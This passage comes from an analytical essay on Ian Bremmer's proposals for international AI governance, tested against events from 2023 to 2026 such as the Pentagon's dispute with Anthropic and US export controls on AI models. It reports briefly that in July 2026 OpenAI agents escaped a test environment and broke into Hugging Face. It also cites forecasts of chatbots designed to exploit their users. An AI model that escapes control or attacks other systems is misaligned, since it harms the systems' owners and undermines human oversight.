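The most contested proposal is that technology companies should attend international summits on AI and sign the agreements. Bremmer and Suleyman thought any system that left out the people who control AI would fail, though they did not want companies to have the same rights as states, which act for their citizens. Governments need the companies' knowledge, and a company that signs an agreement has at least accepted some obligations. Bremmer and Suleyman also hoped to avoid the usual cycle in which governments leave an industry alone until it goes too far and then regulate it harshly.

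The International Labour Organization is a precedent for giving companies a formal role in governance. Employers and trade unions have voted in it alongside governments since 1919. Under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, by contrast, governments must protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Which model suits AI depends largely on whether AI companies' interests mostly match the public's, as an employer's interest in safe factories sometimes does, or mostly conflict with them.

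On the day the essay appeared, Bremmer told PBS that governments and companies would need a "hybrid model" of governance, but he seemed unsure how far to go, adding, "I don't know if that means as treaty signatories". In practice, companies have signed pledges rather than treaties. Seven companies, including Inflection AI, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen, including one from China, did so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed the first set but thought pledges were no substitute for binding law.

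One objection to making companies signatories is that it gives them a formal voice in rules for people who never chose them. *The AI power paradox* concedes that companies may not derive legitimacy from democracy, a social contract or the provision of public goods. Bremmer and Suleyman answered that governments would keep the veto, and that scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups would also have seats. Their analogy with finance weakens their case for including companies, because the Financial Stability Board can deal with the largest banks without making them members. Its members are public authorities and international bodies.

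The other main objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Bremmer and Suleyman warned governments to guard against it and wrote that companies should not always have a say. Their demand that regulators have their own experts and direct access to models is a stronger safeguard than this advice, because it would make regulators less dependent on what companies choose to tell them.

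Suleyman's position makes regulatory capture a practical concern. He and Bremmer disclosed that he led Inflection AI, which kept its models closed. They proposed licences, safety tests and powers to remove open models, all of which could burden competitors with open models more than Inflection. The proposals would have restricted Inflection too, and Suleyman's position doesn't make them wrong. In March 2024, he left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business.

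Bremmer and Suleyman cited the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, charities and researchers, as an example of a good mixed forum. Technology companies founded it in 2016, and Suleyman was one of its first two chairs, which he and Bremmer did not mention. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that the partnership had changed its corporate members' behaviour. This is a poor precedent for a proposal that relies on civil society to balance the companies.

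Other critics doubted that governments should be building new international institutions. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argued in *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* (2023) that regulation has to start with national governments. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), thought rivalry between states left little room for powerful new bodies and preferred to strengthen existing ones. Both criticisms also apply to many other proposals from the period, but Schaake's is more damaging to Bremmer and Suleyman's because a stability board can't direct national authorities to enforce laws that don't exist. Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that national laws are of little use if a dangerous model can come from anywhere.

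In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed Bremmer and Schaake to a 39-member advisory body on AI. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired it, and its members included executives from OpenAI and Microsoft, though all members served as individuals. The body's final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It considered a new international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet.

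### AI in *Top Risks*, 2024 to 2026

Bremmer was less hopeful in his firm's forecasts. In January 2024 Eurasia Group ranked "Ungoverned AI" fourth among the year's risks and gave four reasons why rules would fall behind the technology. Politics would limit the rules to what governments could agree on and companies didn't object to. Inertia would set in as leaders turned to wars and the economy. Governments and companies would defect from voluntary agreements that had become burdensome. Finally, the technology would move too fast.

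The entry disclosed Bremmer's UN role. Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that the scientific body Bremmer had proposed five months earlier would be a useful first step, but that it would take time and would not "fix" AI safety any more than the IPCC had fixed climate change. They also called AI technology "well beyond plausible containment" and thought governments should work on the incentives behind it, including the companies' business models. This view is hard to reconcile with a board whose job includes containing dangerous models.

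The forecast of defection came true, mostly a year late. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the next month the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. Open models also spread, as forecast. But there is little evidence that AI disinformation caused the unprecedented political chaos that Bremmer and Kupchan had expected in the 2024 elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low number.

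AI fell to eighth place in Eurasia Group's 2025 risk ranking, under the title "AI unbound". The firm now expected most governments to choose lighter regulation and international cooperation to falter. Bremmer and Kupchan thought real limits would come only when developers ran short of data, computing power, energy or money. Bremmer complained in CBS News' *International leadership, Trump's presidency and AI named as geopolitical risks for 2025* that regulation was not keeping up with innovation. The forecast was broadly right about the US federal government, but California passed a law that September requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

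The 2026 entry, "AI eats its users", again ranked eighth in Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* but had a different subject. Bremmer and Kupchan predicted that AI companies under pressure from investors would copy the worst habits of social media. They expected advertising inside conversations, chatbots built to keep people talking, and artificial companions that exploit their users' insecurities. They cited a survey in which 42% of American high-school students said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship. (The share who had done so themselves was probably lower.) They also warned that users would be unable to tell neutral information from paid influence. When OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it labelled them and kept them separate from the answers, which is milder than the forecast.

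Bremmer's explanation of the problem had changed by 2026. In 2023 he and Suleyman had stressed that governments neither understood nor controlled AI. He and Kupchan now wrote that China was deliberately restricting chatbots designed to hold people's attention, while Washington let private profit come before its citizens' well-being. If China can restrict these products and Washington chooses not to, Washington lacks the will to act, and giving companies a seat at an international summit would do little to change that.

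### Bremmer's views in 2026

Bremmer kept calling for international oversight during 2026. At Davos in January, he warned of "an AI Cuban missile crisis type moment" if US-China relations went badly (GZERO Media, *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?*). At the Munich Security Conference in February, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI (GZERO Media, *Ian Bremmer*). In July, he argued that neither the technology companies nor the US government could oversee AI alone (GZERO Media, *Why AI needs a global referee*, 2026). He pointed out that many startups already used cheap Chinese models, so American rules would not reach them.

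Bremmer's most significant change of view came on 31 August, after more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, along with Bill Gates and others, had urged the US government to slow AI development. "I'm increasingly convinced that they are right," he said in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), though he doubted the government would do so. One reason he changed his view was that in July OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. He had written in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* (2023) that the real catastrophic threat was people misusing AI, but in this case the agents did something dangerous that nobody had told them to do.

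Bremmer did not accept every warning. In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), on 14 September, he argued that the risks dominating the headlines may not be the ones to worry about. Two days later he examined the wave of doomsday predictions in a column, *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026). By the end of the month he thought the United States and China were heading for confrontation rather than cooperation, according to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026). On 7 October, in GZERO Media's *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026), he discussed a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the public must accept some harm from AI because the benefits are greater. The remark illustrates the legitimacy problem, since nobody elected Altman to make that trade-off for the public.

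### The three regimes in late 2026

The scientific body is the only one of the three that exists in a recognisable form. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. China voted for the appointments and the United States voted against them. The panel resembles the IPCC quite closely. It summarises existing research in a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and does not cover military uses. It has no right to enter laboratories and test their models, a power Suleyman considered essential, so its knowledge of the newest systems depends on what companies publish or agree to show.

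Less has happened that resembles the arms-control regime. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify this. In the summer of 2026 the two governments appeared to be exploring ways to keep the strongest models from malign actors, according to the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. Bremmer and Suleyman had expected cooperation to begin roughly there. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, instead saw the two countries moving further apart.

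After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said after the presidents met again in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. A channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit or verify anything. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles nine years later. A similar delay would be much more serious with AI because it improves so quickly.

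Nothing like the Geotechnology Stability Board exists. The nearest equivalent is a network of government AI safety institutes that compare methods for testing models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched it in November 2024. China is not a member. The network has no authority over companies and cannot order anyone to remove a model. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of emergency that Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind, since one company's AI had attacked another's computers. METR, a private non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. No international body was responsible for investigating the incident or warning other companies and governments.

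## The 2025 revision: companies and the state combined

In May 2025 Bremmer revised his thesis in a second *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Technopolar Paradox". He no longer expected either technology companies or governments to win outright. He argued that company and state power were merging in the United States, while in China the state had taken full control. This argument can be tested against later events, especially three disputes between AI companies and the US government in 2026.

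### Three futures and what came of them

Bremmer's 2021 essay described three possible futures, one for each type of company. In a GZERO Media summary of the new essay, he compared those futures with what had happened.

| Who prevails | The future Bremmer imagined in 2021 | His account in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States and their national champions | The internet splits up, and companies serve their home states | This happened in China, but only partly in the United States |
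| Globalist companies | Companies take control of digital space from governments and operate across borders | Security rivalry broke up the open world market they needed |
| Techno-utopians | A technological elite replaces the state and provides public goods | Some of these founders tried to capture the US government instead |

His explanation starts with security. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China led governments to take back control of industries they had left to the market. The United States banned exports of advanced chips, blacklisted Chinese companies and subsidised factories at home. China responded with its own restrictions and finished subduing its technology companies.

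This hurt globalist companies such as Apple and Tesla, which relied on open markets and international supply chains. National champions did well, and Bremmer's examples are Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the American military. He probably overstated the harm to the globalists, since Apple made a record profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year. But Apple had to move production out of China and bargain with the White House over tariffs.

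The techno-utopians changed course too. Bremmer argued that new technologies such as AI need state support to grow, so founders who had hoped to escape the state now had reason to seek control of it. Some had also turned against democracy. His main example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump and other Republicans win the 2024 elections. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new office that dismissed tens of thousands of civil servants and gained access to large stores of government data.

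Bremmer concluded that the world was dividing between a "technopolar" United States, where a few companies and their owners shape national policy, and a China whose companies serve the Communist Party. He expected that most other countries would have to lean towards one or the other. He thought the two systems were growing alike because both concentrate power in people whom the public cannot hold to account. The paradox in his title is that technologies that were supposed to spread power and information are making centralised control more effective.

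### How much Bremmer conceded

Bremmer gave up much of his original argument, though he did not say that his critics had been right. He conceded that the state was in control in China, and his account of the United States supports Walt and Drezner's point that companies depend on governments. If Musk could have got what he wanted through his companies alone, he would have had little reason to spend so much on an election.

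The word "technopolar" also changed meaning. In 2025 Bremmer described a world with "two poles of concentrated power", both of them countries rather than companies. This is close to an ordinary bipolar world.

He could reply that who directs a country's government matters more than which country is a pole. If technology executives write American policy, they gain the state's strength. The best test of this claim about political influence is what happens when the executives and elected officials disagree.

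### Musk's fall

The columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2025) attacked the claim within two weeks, in *Tech bros are facing the end of the 'technipolar moment'*. (The misspelling is in the headline.) He wrote that the seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, but that the industry had surprisingly little political influence for its size. Musk seemed to have lost his place in Trump's inner circle, and DOGE had achieved very little.

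Wooldridge was right about Musk, who left the government at the end of May. On 5 June he and Trump quarrelled in public over Trump's budget bill. Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. In July Trump signed the bill, which ended the tax credits for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. He did not carry out his threat to cancel the contracts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

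Musk's authority in government lasted only as long as Trump wanted it to, so Bremmer's term for his role, a "leveraged buyout", doesn't quite fit, because someone who buys a company owns it. Bremmer did write that the industry's hold on Washington might prove temporary. SpaceX's power was much more secure, and it survived Musk's quarrel with Trump because the company supplied rockets and capsules that the government needed and had no good substitute for.

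Musk's fall is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to stop American states from regulating AI, which many technology companies had wanted. The same month he agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, and Nvidia recovered part of a large market. This looks like the merger of interests that Bremmer described, but the government set the terms.

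### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was in some ways a national champion. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, its AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The two sides fell out over who could decide how the military used the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail.

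In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with AI-enabled surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers did not raise such concerns and would never have a veto over the military.

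On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

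Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, accusing the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

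On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. He also held that the company's motives didn't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

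On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the wider boycott.

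Each side could decide only for itself. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had more bargaining power because it had other suppliers and could frighten off Anthropic's customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic also had much less control over its product than Musk had over Starlink in Ukraine. Lin found that it could not see how the military used Claude, change a model already in use or switch it off, so its restrictions existed only in the contract. Its leverage came from future models because, as Katsas pointed out, the military needs up-to-date versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how to train them. The government also wanted access to Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. In April,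 seven weeks after Trump's ban, White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on it.

The case fits neither part of Bremmer's revision well. A government captured by the technology industry would be unlikely to treat a leading AI company this way unless a rival company was behind it, and Lin's account gives no sign of that. Anthropic could also sue the government and partly win, which no Chinese technology company could expect to do against the Communist Party. The American and Chinese systems still differ considerably in how far the state must answer for its treatment of companies.

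### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Sophia Cai and Cheyenne Haslett, 2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said officials had asked for the company's opinion. Senior officials then spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

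When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The government had never applied export controls to AI models in this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

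Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks after the letter, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July, according to Tristan Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

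The Commerce Department clearly made the decision here. It needed no vote in Congress or court order, and Anthropic complied at once. Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted an international board with authority to remove a dangerous model, but a single national agency was able to do this with a letter, at least for a model that ran on servers its maker controlled.

The government's reasons for relenting are less clear. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argued that the controls were difficult to sustain while models with similar abilities remained available elsewhere. If so, Anthropic had some leverage, because the ban hurt an American company without removing the danger. But Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards, so the government may have got what it wanted.

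The government has since quietly gone further. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give it access to their strongest models before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. He pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Bremmer's worry about unaccountable power applies well to this arrangement, although the state seems to have more power in it than the companies.

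### The NSA's request

The latest dispute is over research rather than a product. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their AI models had found in existing cryptography.

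OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, but this does not necessarily mean they refused, since they could have limited the research privately.

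So far the decision has been up to the companies. They had the models and the findings, and the government apparently learned of at least some of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. The NSA has asked civilian researchers for restraint before, and around 1980 it persuaded many American cryptographers to voluntarily submit their papers for review before publication. But the agency knew far more about codes then than they did. If two companies can now find weaknesses that the agency has not found, this is better evidence for Bremmer's original thesis than either of Anthropic's earlier disputes.

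Still, this evidence is limited. In June the government also began with a request, then turned it into an order within a day. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has tried to compel the companies, so nobody knows whether they could resist.

### Countries caught between

Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the United States has no stable balance between AI companies and the state. He agreed with Bremmer that the companies are geopolitical actors, largely because they understand the technology better than regulators do. They also spend far more on it. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 financial year. (The comparison leaves out military research and counts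 much more than research on the private side.)

Segal saw China's settled relationship with its companies as an advantage, because everyone knows the Communist Party sets the goals. He wanted Washington to build strong relations with its own companies and warned that politicising them would make foreign partners distrust American AI. The June shutdown supports his warning, because a bank in Frankfurt or a hospital in Seoul that used Fable 5 lost it overnight over a dispute in Washington that didn't involve it.

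In *Digital Disintegration*, a 2025 essay in *International Organization*, the political scientist Stephen Weymouth traced the fragmentation of the digital world to states' efforts to confront the power of AI companies. Bremmer had put more weight on rivalry between states. In Weymouth's account, company power and state control can grow together, because governments respond to the companies by tightening control. This explains Europe's interest in "digital sovereignty" better than the American chip controls, which were aimed at China. Even in Europe, though, governments now have reason to fear the American state as well as American companies.

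Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe has called for governments to demand transparency and accountability from technology companies, and for Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Transparency would help regulators enforce laws such as the Digital Services Act, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, when European users needed a comparable model outside the US government's reach. Segal doubted that middle powers could catch up if progress keeps requiring so much money, energy and computing power. By his figures, Europe produced three notable AI models in 2024, compared with forty in the United States and fifteen in China.
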